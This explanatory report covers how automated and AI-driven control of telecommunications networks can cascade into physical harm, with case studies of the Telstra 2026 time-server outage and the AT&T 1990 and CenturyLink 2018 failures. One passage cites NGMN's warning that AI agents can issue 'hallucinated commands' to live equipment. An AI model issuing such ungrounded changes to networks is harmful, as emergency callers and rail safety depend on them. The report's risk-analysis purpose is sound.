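# Cascading physical harm from automated control of telecommunications networks

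## What automated network control is and who relies on it

Automated network control is the use of software to run a telecommunications network without a person approving each change. The software measures the state of the network, chooses new settings and applies them, sometimes in under a second. Some operators have run parts of their mobile networks this way for about a decade. They are now automating more of their equipment and adding AI.

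Most of the traffic on these networks is video, messages and web pages. The same masts, cables and computers also carry calls to ambulance, fire and police services. Air traffic control organisations lease circuits from telecoms operators to send voice and radar data between their sites. Train drivers and signallers communicate by radio, and a telecoms operator sometimes owns the cables connecting the radio masts, even where the railway owns the masts. Cars send crash alerts over mobile networks, which some driverless vehicles also use to contact a remote human helper.

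### How a call crosses the network

IEEE's *Mobile Network* divides a mobile network into two main parts. The radio access network consists of the masts and base stations that phones and vehicles connect to. The core network consists of the central systems that identify devices, set up calls and route data.

When someone makes a mobile call, their phone checks for a usable signal and connects by radio to a nearby base station. Each base station serves one or more cells, which are the areas its radio signals cover. Fibre or microwave links, called backhaul, carry the call to the operator's core network. The core checks the identity on the SIM card and keeps track of which cells the phone is near. On 4G, Commsbrief's *What is a mobile core network?* explains, the core works with a separate call-handling system, the IP Multimedia Subsystem, to carry speech as data. If the person being called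 uses another operator, the call passes through that operator's core and reaches them from a base station nearby. The American mobile company Cape says the whole trip takes milliseconds. An emergency call starts the same way, but the network must identify which emergency call centre covers the caller's location and deliver the call there. For that call to get through, the cell, the backhaul, the core, the voice system and the line to the call centre must all work at the same time.

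Two kinds of traffic share this path. Calvo's *ISSU or how to upgrade network software without disrupting operations* describes the user plane as the part of the core that transmits the data traffic. The control plane is the messages and software that determine where that traffic goes: which cell a phone is in, which phone should ring, and which cable leads to which city. A control-plane fault can stop every call even when every mast has power and every cable is intact.

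Three supporting services matter for the rest of the subject, because almost everything else depends on them:

- Routing is the work of routers, the computers at a network's junctions. They hold tables of which link leads towards which destination, and they send each other updates when a link fails.
- Name lookup turns a name into the numerical address that equipment needs in order to send anything. The core's own systems use it too, so a healthy server can drop out of reach simply because nothing can find its address.
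- Network time is a shared clock. Neighbouring base stations on the same frequency often have to transmit in step to within a few millionths of a second, or they interfere with each other.

### What the software does unattended

Load balancing moves phones from crowded parts of the network to emptier ones. The British operator Virgin Media O2 added central software for this and related tasks to its 2G and 3G networks in 2016 and later to 5G. The company says the software makes 22,000 decisions a day, roughly one every four seconds, which is too fast for an engineer to review each one.

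Other software switches equipment off to save electricity. At the British network EE, machine learning predicts the quiet hours at each site, and the system then puts some of the site's 4G capacity carriers (extra frequency layers for busy times) to sleep. TelecomTV's *BT Group rolls-out energy-saving ‘cell sleep’ technology to EE mobile sites nationwide* says the carriers wake within seconds if demand surges. According to ISPreview, the rollout covers more than 19,500 sites. Because only the extra layers sleep, callers would normally still have some signal if a carrier failed to wake, though the cell would be crowded. Jan Hofmeyr, who heads the telecoms business at Amazon's cloud division, argued in Fierce Network's *Telcos find AI’s next big use case* (2026) that antennas should be off or at low power by default and power up when needed. A controller that did nothing could then leave people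 with poor coverage or none, whereas today it would mostly waste power. Hofmeyr also called AI for energy management "in its infancy".

Software also repairs faults unattended. Where network functions run as programs on ordinary servers (virtual equipment), the platform commonly restarts a program that has stopped responding. The Spanish group Telefónica has software that looks for "flapping", a connection that keeps switching between working and not working. Operator Watch's *Why Telefónica’s Journey to Autonomous Network Level 4 Depends on Operations* (2026) reports that the software tries to find and correct the cause, and if it can't, it can block the port and create a job for field staff. Telefónica says this has cut the effect of flapping on services by 70%. *AT&T Geo Modeler™* (Savoor, 2025) describes a system, live across the United States, that works out within seconds how neighbouring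 masts can cover the gap when one fails, for example by changing antenna angles. Rerouting by AI agents (programs built on an AI model that plan and carry out several steps) is at an earlier stage. Google Cloud reports that the New Zealand operator One NZ is trialling agents that independently reroute traffic or reset network settings to restore call quality.

Automation is also used to install software updates. Telefónica's German company has automated the updating of several core functions while they stay in service, according to Telefónica's *ISSU*. This avoids a planned interruption, but it also means that a faulty update goes into equipment that is carrying live calls.

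It is harder to establish how much of this happens without people than company announcements suggest. O2 Telefónica's release on its software model of 28,000 German mobile sites, reproduced in TelecomTV's *Digital twin puts O2 Telefónica mobile network on autopilot*, describes the model as controlling most processes independently, but also as "automatically" suggesting improvements, which is a much weaker claim. AT&T calls its adjustments fully automated but also describes them as recommendations that employees monitor. According to *Network Automation and Autonomy Phase III* (2026), from the mobile operators' alliance NGMN, most operators have automated tasks within separate parts of the network, and people still approve at least some of the decisions. The radio access network is a partial exception, since NGMN describes closed loops there as already widely available.

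### One closed loop, step by step

A closed loop is software that measures the network, decides on a change, makes it and measures again, without waiting for a person. *Self-Organizing Networks (SON) for 5G networks* (2024), from the mobile standards body 3GPP, divides this process into monitoring, analysis, decision, execution and evaluation.

Suppose a concert ends and cell A, next to the venue, is at 95% of capacity, while cell B, which overlaps it, is at 40%. A phone normally moves from A to B, called a handover, once B's signal is 3 decibels stronger than A's, or about twice as powerful. Engineers have already set the range within which the software may adjust that threshold.

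1. Monitoring: the software collects load figures from both cells.
2. Analysis: it finds A above its target and B with room to spare.
3. Decision: it picks a new trigger of 0 decibels, so that phones in the overlap leave A as soon as B's signal is equally strong.
4. Execution: A's base station sends B's the proposed change, as a difference from the current value, along with the reason for it. This exchange comes from 3GPP's *38.300 v19.3.0*, and it matters because B could otherwise hand the same phones straight back. A then starts moving phones, and B under 3GPP's rules checks whether it can admit each one.
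5. Evaluation: the software measures again. If A has fallen to 70% and B has risen to 65%, it leaves the new trigger in place and goes back to monitoring.

If things have got worse, the software may need to restore the earlier settings. 3GPP's *Concepts and background* includes this fallback in its model of the loop as a step that "may be needed".

Several features of the loop affect safety. 3GPP standardises the messages around the algorithm but leaves the algorithm to suppliers, so two networks that both follow the standard can react differently to the same overload. NGMN puts the faster radio loops at between 10 milliseconds and one second, which is too fast for people to approve each change, so they have to set limits beforehand. The evaluation step can only catch harm that shows up in the measurements. Emergency calls are a tiny share of traffic, so a change that improved the average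 while cutting off a few callers at the edge of cell A could be judged a success.

### Four sources of error

The concert example can go wrong in four ways, and they call for different remedies.

A person can give the software a wrong instruction. For example, an engineer who means to let the trigger move by 3 decibels might type 30, and the software then operates as instructed within a range that makes no sense. Wrong configurations of this general kind can affect far more than one cell. ITPro's *Rogers Communication to invest C$10 billion in AI, oversight following outage* reported that a missing filter at the Canadian operator Rogers let internet traffic overwhelm the routers.

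In a software fault, the instruction is right but the program doesn't do what its designers meant. A new release might apply cell A's trigger to every cell in the region, or crash the base station when it receives an unusual value.

A program with no faults can still make bad decisions if its input data is wrong. If B's load counter is stuck at 40% when B is full, the software will keep sending phones there. Network records can also be wrong. Operator Watch reports that staff at Telefónica's Brazilian company complained of gaps in the inventory, the list of what equipment exists and how it connects. Telefónica responded with a tool that infers the missing connections and uses them to group related fault reports, which reduced the relevant tickets by around 44%. This is a sensible use of an imperfect record, since grouping reports does not change the live network. The inferences would have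 to be right far more often if a controller used them to reroute traffic.

Finally, an automated controller can make a wrong decision even when the instruction, code and data are all correct. While one program moves phones from A to B, an energy-saving program detects that B is lightly used and puts part of it to sleep. Each program is optimizing for its own target, but together they cut off the concertgoers. 3GPP calls such programs "SON functions in conflict" and provides for a coordinating function to detect, prevent or resolve the conflict. NGMN warns that conflicts also occur between parts of a network, since an improvement in one part can harm another or the service as a whole. NGMN notes that AI agents can also generate "hallucinated commands", plausible-looking instructions with no sound basis, and it wants a final check between the agent and the live equipment.

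In a program that follows written rules, it is fairly easy to tell a software fault from a wrong decision. The program has a fault if it departed from its rules, and it made a wrong decision if it followed bad ones. The distinction is harder to draw for a trained model because nobody wrote down what it should choose in each situation.

Outage reports often fail to distinguish between the four. "Configuration error" can mean that an engineer typed a wrong value, that a script copied one from an outdated inventory, or that a controller calculated it. An outage may also have several sources, as when a person makes a mistake and faulty software fails to reject it. Anyone who classifies incidents should record who or what issued the change, whether the equipment carried it out as written, and whether the data behind it matched the real network. If a report omits who or what issued the change,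 the incident is weak evidence about automation. Most outages so far have come from ordinary software faults and human mistakes, so it would be wrong to attribute every failure at a heavily automated operator to AI.

### From error to injury

Whichever source an error has, it must pass through several stages before anyone gets hurt:

1. Control error: a person or a program makes a harmful change, or fails to make a necessary one.
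2. Loss of service: phones can't connect, or a circuit stops carrying data. Spare capacity or a quick return to the old settings often prevents this.
3. Loss of a safety function: the lost service was one that somebody needed for protection, such as an emergency call or a radar feed.
4. Failure of the fallback: the substitute doesn't work either. It may be another operator's network, a backup radio, or a procedure such as holding departing aircraft on the ground.
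5. Injury: someone needed the function during that time and came to harm because it was missing.

This gives a simple way to set out the risk. The expected number of injury-causing events in a year is

rate of control errors × P(service lost) × P(safety function lost) × P(fallback fails) × P(injury),

where each P is the probability of that stage given that all the earlier ones have happened. The condition is easy to neglect and can change the answer enormously. Suppose that a backup line fails on one day in a hundred for reasons of its own. If it runs through the same router as the main line, and the control error disables that router, the probability that the fallback fails is close to 1. An assessor who entered 0.01 would understate the risk by a factor of nearly a hundred. Engineers call this a common-cause failure: one fault disables both a system and its backup.

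The number of customers without service measures only the second stage. A national network could lose mobile data for an hour at night without harming anyone, while calls still went through. But a ten-minute failure of a single cell in a valley that no other operator covers could lead to a death if someone there goes into cardiac arrest and the people nearby have no other way to call an ambulance.

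## Mapping which safety services share a network, with the Telstra outage of July 2026 as the example

A dependency map helps find common-cause failures before they happen. It can be a simple spreadsheet that lists what each safety service runs on, what its backup is, and what the backup runs on.

1. List the safety services in the area, such as emergency calls, train radio, hospital alarms and air traffic circuits. Ask the organisations that run them, because the network operator may not know they are there.
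2. For each service, list the network functions it uses: cell, backhaul, core, voice system, and the routing, name lookup and network time behind those.
3. Name the backup, and whatever switches the service over to it.
4. List everything that the backup and the switch use, in the same detail.
5. Mark each entry that appears on both sides. If nobody can say what a backup uses, treat it as shared until someone finds out.
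6. Repeat the exercise for the marked entries. A time server has backups of its own, and they depend on something too.
7. Note what happens when the service and its backup have both gone, for example that trains stop.

People tend to skip steps 4 to 6, which mattered most when the Australian operator Telstra lost much of its mobile network on 8 July 2026.

### How a time server came to give out a date in 2006

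Telstra is Australia's largest mobile operator, with more than 22 million mobile services according to Knight (2026). Its equipment gets the date and time from Network Time Protocol (NTP) servers, which are arranged in layers called strata. A reference clock, such as an atomic clock or a GPS receiver, is stratum 0. A stratum 1 server reads that clock directly, a stratum 2 server gets the time from a stratum 1 server, and so on. The arrangement is cheap, but UTS's *A timing glitch was behind Telstra's nationwide outage* (2026) points out that an error in one stratum 1 server can reach everything below it.

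The fullest account of what went wrong is the *Findings Report on the July 8th Telstra Outage* (2026) by Technology Audit Partners, a consultancy that Telstra hired. The consultancy judged the original 2010 design sound. In that design, three national reference sources fed two stratum 2 servers, in Sydney and Melbourne, which fed three stratum 3 servers, in Sydney, Melbourne and Perth.

In 2020 Telstra replaced the ageing hardware and weakened this design. The new chassis could not pass time between two servers in the same box, so the stratum 3 servers in Melbourne and Sydney could each take time only from the other city's stratum 2 server. Telstra also let the servers take time from any source they could find, including machines lower in the hierarchy. A server could then copy a clock that was copying it, which the consultants call looping. They found no evidence that the staff involved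 knew of this risk.

The new chassis came with a GPS card, which Telstra kept as a spare that someone would have to connect by hand. The card needed a software update. GPS satellites broadcast the week as a number from 0 to 1,023, then restart at 0, most recently in April 2019. A receiver has to work out which 1,024-week cycle it is in, and the card's old software could get this wrong after a restart. iTnews' *Telstra sowed seeds for its July mobile outage in 2020* (2026) reports that the manufacturer had been issuing warnings since 2020. Telstra told a Senate hearing that it had found a notice from 2022 and a reminder from January 2026. TelSoc's *CommsDay Story of the Week* (2026) of 20 July reports that Telstra had judged the update unnecessary because the card was not the server's main source of time.

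That stopped being true in October 2025. Melbourne's stratum 3 server was losing its link to Sydney several times a day, and staff worked around this by connecting it to the GPS card. They did not document the change properly, and nobody revisited the decision about the update. The connection also promoted the server to stratum 1, level with the national reference sources, so its time now carried more weight elsewhere in the network. Before that, the server had been showing up as stratum 5 because it was taking time from a machine it was supposed to supply, but Technology Audit Partners say staff did not recognise this warning sign.

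The decision not to update was defensible while the card sat idle. A dependency map should therefore record the assumption behind each risk rating next to the rating, so that the rating is reviewed when the assumption changes. The map also has to be based on the live equipment. The consultants found no record of the server's configuration outside the server itself, and a map drawn from Telstra's documents on 7 July would probably have shown Melbourne getting its time from Sydney.

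In the early hours of 8 July, technicians replaced the Melbourne chassis to fix a backup power fault. When they switched it back on at 2:50am, the GPS card reset and calculated a date 1,024 weeks in the past, 22 November 2006, which the server began supplying. Telstra had time servers in three cities, but the others copied this date and then copied one another. Equipment that checked several time sources accepted the 2006 date once most of them gave it. Taking a majority among several clocks is a good defence against a single bad one only if the clocks get their time independently, and placing them in different cities does not ensure that.

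In the consultants' account, people made the changes and a long-established type of time software spread the date, with no AI or modern closed-loop controller involved. Unless it checked its input data against a separate clock, a closed-loop controller on the same network would have been exposed to the same error, because it needs correct timestamps to put its measurements in order.

### What the wrong date stopped

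Network equipment proves its identity with certificates that are valid only between two dates, so one issued in 2025 is not yet valid in 2006. TelSoc reports that certificates became invalid and devices failed to register. From about 4am, the parts of the core that track 4G phones began to reset, which disconnected their users. Too little capacity remained for everyone to reconnect, and the network became overloaded. At its peak, the fault affected about 45% of all calls and data sessions on Telstra's mobile network, according to the company's chief executive in *Triple Zero Senate Inquiry, opening statement from Vicki Brady*.

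Telstra noticed a problem at 4:20am and isolated the server at 7:11am. It first told the Senate that the trouble had begun at 3:38am, but in September it corrected this to 2:50am, which means the fault went unnoticed for 90 minutes rather than 42. Technology Audit Partners give several reasons for the delay: alarms from the time servers did not reach the standard monitoring tools, support staff could not find details of that night's work or whom to contact, and the two engineers most involved had gone on mandatory rest. Most calls and data were working by 10am, and Telstra had dealt with the original fault by 4pm.

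A second fault then came to light. Some people who dialled Triple Zero (000, the Australian emergency number) got an error message, after which their phone might try another operator's network. Telstra warned in *Our mobile network outage has been resolved* that this could take up to 90 seconds and suggested using a different phone. The fault had the same origin as the first but needed a separate fix, which Telstra applied at 10:38am on 9 July. Test calls to Triple Zero had succeeded on the first morning, while the number of failed calls was rising. A few test calls can easily miss a fault that affects only some callers.

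When Telstra detects a failed emergency call, it contacts the caller in what it calls a welfare check. It told the Senate in July that there had been 604 of these and later revised the figure to 611:

| Outcome of the welfare check | Callers |
|---|---|
| Said they needed no help | 338 |
| Said emergency services were already there or had been contacted | 102 |
| Did not respond, so Telstra referred them to police | 148 |
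| Referred to an emergency service for help | 23 |

At least 125 of the 611, about a fifth, therefore seem to have been real emergencies. Many of the others may have been people testing the line, as Telstra suspected at the time, according to Cove's *Telstra Australia outage sparks triple-0 emergency as new fault emerges*. Other operators' networks provided a partial backup through camp-on, in which a phone switches network to make an emergency call. They carried about 3,200 more Triple Zero calls from Telstra customers than average. But only 172 of the people who made the 604 failed calls in the first count later got through that way.

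Telstra says that 59,321 emergency calls connected during the outage, which would put the failure rate at about 1%. The rate for its own customers may have been higher, because Telstra also answers Triple Zero calls from every other operator's customers and does not say whether the total includes them. A call that Telstra failed to detect also could not lead to a welfare check.

Police reported no adverse outcomes from their follow-ups. They also looked into a death in South Australia on 8 July that a senator had linked to the outage. Telstra said that the area had good signal and no active outage, and that someone had reached Triple Zero from another number (SBS News, *Telstra says no 'active outage' in area where person died*, 2026). Police had ruled out a link, according to a 10 July headline in The Nightly's *News and politics live updates* (2026). Nobody appears to have confirmed any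 death or serious injury from the outage.

### Why the trains stopped

The Australian Rail Track Corporation (ARTC) runs 9,600 km of track across five states. Its controllers speak to drivers through cab radios that work over Telstra's 4G network. When that contact failed, ARTC stopped its trains, which also halted passenger services on two lines in New South Wales. *Telstra outage disrupts national rail network* (Cook, 2026) reports that the signals and track had no fault. V/Line, which runs regional trains in Victoria, also used Telstra's 4G and stopped its trains. It cancelled more than 300 services, and Country News' *Train services gradually return after telco outage* reports that some passengers had to spend the night in hotels.

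V/Line's trains carried satellite phones as a backup, on an entirely different network. V/Line's chief executive, Will Tieppo, said in Information Age's *Telstra outage shouldn't have stopped trains* that the phones were set to take over when 4G was unavailable. He said that 4G kept returning briefly during the outage, and each time the satellite phone reconnected to it and stopped acting as the backup. A Transport Victoria official gave a slightly different explanation in Bay 93.9's *V/Line services still on hold* (2026), that the satellite system wasn't "talking to" the 4G network. On either account, the backup depended in some way on the 4G network.

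A map that listed only a satellite backup would have missed this, so the procedure includes the switch to the backup. A test that turned 4G off completely would probably have missed it too. Backups need testing against a main service that keeps cutting in and out, or that works but gives wrong results.

The last fallback, stopping the trains, worked. V/Line ran no trains from Wednesday morning until midday on Thursday, when service resumed after staff had tested the radio link to individual trains. The railways had lost a safety function and its first backup, and they accepted the disruption to avoid running trains that nobody could contact.

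Telecoms executives put much of the blame on the railways. The infrastructure entrepreneur Bevan Slattery argued in TelSoc's *CommsDay Story of the Week* (2026) of 10 July that a mobile network is designed to work 99.95% of the time, and that a rail operator whose trains stop without it has designed its own system badly. A 99.95% target allows about four and a half hours of downtime a year. He has a point, and Knight notes that Melbourne's metropolitan trains use private radio towers. But parts of some rail routes have coverage from only one mobile operator, according to The New Daily (2026), so a backup there would have to use satellite or a private network.

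### The completed map

The table applies the procedure to the services that feature in the public accounts.

| Service | Main path | Backup | What the backup needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency calls from Telstra phones | Telstra's radio and core networks | Another operator's network | Coverage there, and a phone that switches when its own network returns an error | Partly worked |
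| V/Line train radio | Telstra 4G | Satellite phone | A clear loss of 4G, so that the phone would take over | Failed, so trains stopped |
| Medical alarms | Mobile data | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Network time | Melbourne server with GPS card | Sydney and Perth servers | Correct time from the servers they copied | Failed |

The medical alarms should worry an assessor most. When senators asked Telstra how many medical alarms and personal safety devices had lost service, it said that these devices generally look like ordinary data connections on its systems, which limited its ability to identify them. Telstra therefore doesn't know how many people had an alarm that would not have worked. Alarm companies know who their customers are and should know which network each device uses, so the assessor has to get the information for this row from them.

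Hospitals have a similar gap. Jason Pearce, of the security company Claroty, told Cyber Daily's *Telstra outage* (2026) that mobile outages can disrupt ambulance coordination, staff duress alarms and alerts from medicine refrigerators. His company sells security for such equipment, and he gives no evidence that any of these failed on 8 July. A good way to fill in the map is to ask, as he suggests, which services would have to stop if the main mobile operator were down for 8, 12 or 24 hours.

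Technology Audit Partners provide a checklist of network functions that can bring down a whole network if they fail, which they call "sovereign functions". These include routing, name lookup, address assignment, software licensing, firewalls and time. Duplicating equipment does not protect these functions well, because each copy takes part in the same exchange of information. A central controller or AI agent with permission to change settings across the network would also belong on the list.

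The consultants' main finding was that Telstra had not treated time as one of these functions. Telstra had told the Senate that the maintenance team followed the correct procedures, but the consultants judged the procedure itself inadequate. It belonged to the highest risk class, yet staff approved it locally, did not check the equipment's software beforehand, and did not test afterwards whether the server was giving the right time. One senator had doubted whether a firm chosen by Telstra would be independent enough, but the published findings are critical of the company. Telstra accepts them in *What we've learned from the external investigation of our July outage*. It has moved its mobile network to newer time servers at all three sites and is reviewing its other critical functions.

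The regulator, ACMA, began investigating whether Telstra had met its obligations on emergency calls and on telling customers about outages. It does not appear to have published any findings by early December 2026. The Triple Zero Custodian, which oversees the emergency call system, is also investigating, according to Telecompaper's *Telstra faces multiple investigations after nationwide outage*.

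### What a shared fault does to the numbers

Suppose a control room has two links, each down 0.1% of the time, or almost nine hours a year. If they fail independently, both are down at once for 0.001 × 0.001 of the year, or about 32 seconds.

Now suppose that 5% of each link's downtime comes from faults that hit both links at once. Reliability engineers call this share β. With q for the fraction of time that each link is down, the fraction of time that both are down is roughly

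βq + ((1 − β)q)².

The first term represents shared faults, and the second represents separate faults that happen to coincide. With q = 0.001 and β = 0.05, shared faults contribute about 26 minutes a year and coinciding faults about 28 seconds. The total is roughly 27 minutes, about fifty times the figure for independent links.

If the shared faults also disabled a third link of the same kind, adding that link would remove almost all of the 28 seconds of yearly downtime caused by independent failures, but none of the 26 minutes caused by shared faults. Telstra's third time server added similarly little protection on 8 July. Cutting β, the share of a link's failures that come from shared faults, from 5% to 1% would prevent 21 minutes of downtime a year.

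The formula also shows how automation could make each link more reliable but the pair less reliable. If an operator put both links under one controller, and this halved each link's downtime to 0.05% but made 20% of the remaining downtime hit both at once, the pair would be down for about 53 minutes a year, twice as long as before. These numbers are invented, and a real controller could make the pair more or less reliable, but anyone who measured the links separately would see only the improvement.

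β is hard to measure because shared failures are rare. If the main link has failed 20 times and the backup worked every time, the true β could still be as high as 14% at the 95% confidence level. β also varies with the type of failure. V/Line's satellite phones might have had a low β for a clean loss of 4G and a β close to 1 for an intermittent one. If a tenth of 4G downtime were intermittent and the phones always failed during it, β would be at least 10%, however reliable the satellites were. The map helps by giving the assessor specific shared faults to estimate one at a time.

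Yearly averages also don't show how long each outage lasts. An average of 27 minutes a year could mean one short interruption every year or a 27-hour outage once every 60 years. A control room might be able to wait out the short interruption but need a completely different plan for the 27-hour outage.

### When two networks depend on each other

Damage spread from Telstra's network to the trains but not back, because the network doesn't depend on trains to run. A failure can pass back and forth between electricity and telecommunications, however, because phone masts need mains power and grid operators use communications links to control their equipment. Sergey Buldyrev and colleagues modelled this in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Nature, 2010), using Italy's 2003 blackout as their example.

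The model has two networks, A and B, with the same number of nodes. Each node in A is paired with one node in B, and the two depend on each other.

1. Remove some of A's nodes at random.
2. Every node in B that has lost its partner fails.
3. In each network, only the largest group of nodes that are still connected to one another keeps working. Smaller groups that have broken away fail.
4. Each new failure disables its partner in the other network, and the process repeats until nothing more fails.

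The mathematics is simplest when the links within each network are random. Let k be the average number of links per node, p the fraction of nodes that survive the initial removal, and S the fraction still working at the end. For a single network,

S = p(1 − e^(−kS)),

and for the two coupled networks,

S = p(1 − e^(−kS))².

The square is there because a node now has to be connected to the main group in both networks.

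With four links per node, a single network declines gradually, and part of it stays connected until 75% of the nodes are removed. In the coupled pair, removing 38% of A's nodes leaves about 37% of each network working. Removing 39% leaves practically nothing, although a single network would still have more than half its nodes working. The collapse is abrupt because few nodes in a small surviving group have partners that are also connected in the other network, so each round of failures sets off another. Once the working fraction falls below about 31%, the failures continue until it reaches zero.

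Hubs, nodes with very many links, make a single network more resistant to random failures. The paper also found that this advantage disappears when two networks are coupled, because a hub may depend on a poorly connected node in the other network and fail along with it.

The model leaves out much of what decides the outcome in practice. Its nodes have no backups or batteries, nobody repairs them, and failures spread instantly. Nodes carry no traffic, so they can't become overloaded as Telstra's core did when phones tried to reconnect. A node either works or fails, whereas the Melbourne time server stayed running and connected but caused damage by supplying a wrong date. The one-to-one dependence is also extreme. In a follow-up the same year, Roni Parshani, Buldyrev and Shlomo Havlin found that the collapse becomes gradual when few enough nodes depend on the other network.

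The 39% threshold is therefore not a forecast for any real network. The model is more useful as a reason to look for loops on the map. If a mast gets its power from a substation that engineers can control only through that mast, a battery at the mast or a separate control link to the substation would break the loop.

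## Tracing how one control error spreads across a network

A dependency map shows which services could fail together, but not how an error in one machine reaches the next. Three large outages, at AT&T in 1990, CenturyLink in 2018 and Amazon Web Services (AWS) in 2025, each spread in a different way:

- Recovery messages: a machine that restarts sends messages that make its neighbours restart.
- Flooding: machines keep copying and forwarding a message that should have died out.
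- Conflicting controllers: one automated program undoes or deletes what another has just done.

Errors can also spread by copying, as when Telstra's time servers passed on a wrong date. A software fault caused AT&T's outage, faulty hardware and a poor configuration caused CenturyLink's, and a timing fault between copies of an automated program caused AWS's. AI did not cause any of the three. AWS is not a telecoms operator, but its outage is the closest of the three to what could go wrong with closed loops in a telecoms network.

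### Recovery messages: AT&T, 15 January 1990

In 1990, AT&T carried about two-thirds of US long-distance calls through 114 large exchanges called 4ESS switches. The switches sent each other messages about calls over a separate signalling network, which was part of AT&T's control plane.

In mid-December 1989 AT&T loaded new software into all 114 switches. Larry Seese, its director of technology development, described the change to the magazine *Telephony*, in remarks reproduced by Neumann (1990), in *Cause of AT&T network failure*. Under the old software, a switch that had restarted sent a message that it was working again, and its neighbours double-checked. Under the new software it simply began sending calls, and its neighbours treated the first call as the sign that it was back. This was quicker. On 15 January it led to the following sequence:

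1. A piece of equipment connecting the New York switch to its long-distance lines developed a fault. The switch told its neighbours to send no more calls and reset the equipment, which took four to six seconds.
2. New York came back and began sending call-setup messages. Each neighbour started to change its record of New York from out of service to in service.
3. At some neighbours, a second message arrived during this update. According to the industry publication BTW Media, which draws on AT&T's technical statement, two messages within a hundredth of a second of each other could damage data and force the signalling processor to restart.
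4. A duplicate processor took over. It ran the same program and had to make the same update, so another close pair of messages could make it restart too. The switch then had no working connection to the signalling network.
5. That switch told its own neighbours that it was out of service, recovered, and began sending them calls. They were now exposed to the same fault.

*All Circuits are Busy Now*, a student paper by Burke (1995), traces the fault to one misplaced instruction. When a second message arrived before the program had finished with the first, the program should have skipped the status update and processed the call. Instead, a "break" command made it leave the whole message-handling block. It then ran a later step without setting up the memory locations that step needed, and wrote over data in use. This explanation is plausible and programmers often repeat it, but AT&T's code is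 not public. Burke also says New York restarted because it was near its load limit, which conflicts with Seese's account of an equipment fault. The evidence for the message timing is better, because AT&T reproduced the failure in a laboratory.

Some simple mathematics shows why the failures kept going, and why AT&T could stop them before it had fixed the program. Suppose that a restarting switch sends each neighbour λ messages a second at random times, and that the neighbour is vulnerable for T seconds. The chance that at least two messages arrive within τ seconds of each other is roughly

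1 − e^(−λ²τT).

If τ is 0.01 seconds and T is 4 seconds, the chance that one switch's restart causes a given neighbour to restart is about 63% at five messages a second and about 4% at one message a second. If every switch has 20 neighbours, one restart causes about 13 more at the higher rate, but only 0.8 at the lower rate, so the chain dies out. All these inputs except τ are invented, and the calculation ignores the duplicate processor, which would lower both results, especially the one for the lower rate. But because λ is squared, a moderate cut in messages can have a large effect. AT&T's engineers suspended traffic on the backup signalling links, which reduced the load on the processors, and the network became stable while the faulty program was still running. They cleared the last link at 11:30pm, about nine hours after the trouble began.

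Identical software also increased the number of further restarts that each restart caused. If only one switch in 20 had run the new program, each restart in the example would have caused about 0.6 more instead of 13, because the other switches would not have passed the fault on. A staged rollout, which makes a change in a small part of the network first, would have protected the network only until the rollout was complete. The new program had already run for a month, including the busy Christmas season, without causing a collapse, so an operator that widened the rollout after one quiet week would still have had the fault in all 114 switches by 15 January. Keeping some switches permanently on different software would protect the network for longer, but the operator would have to maintain and test two programs.

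Stanley Chow, an engineer at a rival switch maker, argued in RISKS Digest (1990) that AT&T should have caught the fault by simulating recovery before release. He also criticised the design for making a whole site appear to have failed when only one piece of equipment had. AT&T said that it had tested the update rigorously but had not predicted this combination of events. Chow had a commercial interest, but his criticism does not rely on hindsight, because restarting a switch under realistic traffic is not an obscure test.

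 The laboratory reproduction also suggests that such a test could have found the fault.

The first visible sign came at 2:25pm, when the map in AT&T's operations centre lit up with warnings, as Time magazine described in *Ghost in The Machine* (1990). A single switch's log would have looked harmless because it showed a successful restart. The pattern across the network revealed the problem, as switches far apart kept leaving service and returning, each soon after a neighbour had come back.

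A daily count of successful calls would not have revealed the outage. AT&T's figures, reproduced by Tamkin, Donaldson and colleagues (1990), show 83 million completed calls on 15 January, within the usual range of 80 to 85 million for a business day. But callers made 148 million attempts instead of the usual 110 million, presumably because people kept redialling. The share that succeeded fell from about 75% to 56% for the day, and to roughly half during the outage.

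AT&T went back to the previous program the next day, then corrected and tested the new one. Its chairman, Robert Allen, said in the Los Angeles Times' *AT&T Reaches Out to Public and Apologizes for Breakdown* (1990) that the fault appeared to lie in a backup feature meant to make the network more reliable. The repair did not fix other companies' switches, and in 1991 signalling failures hit several regional networks. Time reported that the supplier DSC Communications had blamed flaws in its own software. The Los Angeles Times' *Phone Failure Prompts Calls for Regulations* reported that the US regulator then planned to ask phone companies for safeguards to stop failures spreading between parts of a network.

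### Flooding: CenturyLink, December 2018

CenturyLink ran a national fibre network that also carried other phone companies' traffic, including calls to 911, the US emergency number. The optical equipment at each site, or node, exchanged small management packets with its neighbours, separately from customers' traffic.

Early on 27 December 2018, a switching module in Denver generated four malformed management packets. Equipment usually discards such packets at once. These four got through because of features they shared, which the *Summary of CenturyLink's December 27, 2018 outage* (2019) takes from the official report by the Federal Communications Commission:

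- They had a broadcast address, so each node sent them on to every node it was connected to.
- They had a valid header and a valid checksum, a number that equipment uses to detect damaged data, so they appeared genuine.
- They had no expiry time, so no node discarded them for being old.
- They were larger than 64 bytes. Equipment commonly discards anything smaller than that as a fragment.

Suppose each node has four links and forwards every packet it receives over the other three. After h steps, four packets become 4 × 3^h copies, which is about 236,000 after ten steps and 57 million after fifteen. In practice, the flood would overwhelm the nodes' processors before then. If each packet carried a counter that limited it to five steps, the flood would stop after the fifth step, which would involve fewer than a thousand copies. Ordinary internet packets have such a counter.

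The spare routes that protect a fibre network against cable cuts made the flood worse because they allowed the copies to circulate indefinitely. In a network with only one route between any two nodes, the copies would have reached the edges and stopped.

The packets travelled over a management channel that CenturyLink was not using but that the equipment supplier, Infinera, had enabled by default. The FCC concluded that an equipment failure had been "catastrophically exacerbated by a network configuration error". Disabling the channel beforehand would have confined the four packets, regardless of why the module produced them.

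An engineer watching the right measurements would have seen processors at many nodes getting busier without a matching rise in customer traffic. CenturyLink's *Final Transport IP and Local Ethernet Network Event* confirms that processor use rose across the network. The first signs of trouble were a poor guide to the location of its source. The Register (2019) reports that they came from New Orleans at 3:56am Eastern time, while the faulty module was in Denver. Engineers removed the module at 9:02pm, about 17 hours later, but the flood continued because the copies could sustain it without the module.

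To stop the packets from spreading, engineers had to change the other nodes. A repair notice that Bill Horne posted to a telecoms forum, but could not verify, describes engineers removing the secondary channels between devices and adding a filter to change how equipment received the packets. This fits CenturyLink's account of how the packets spread.

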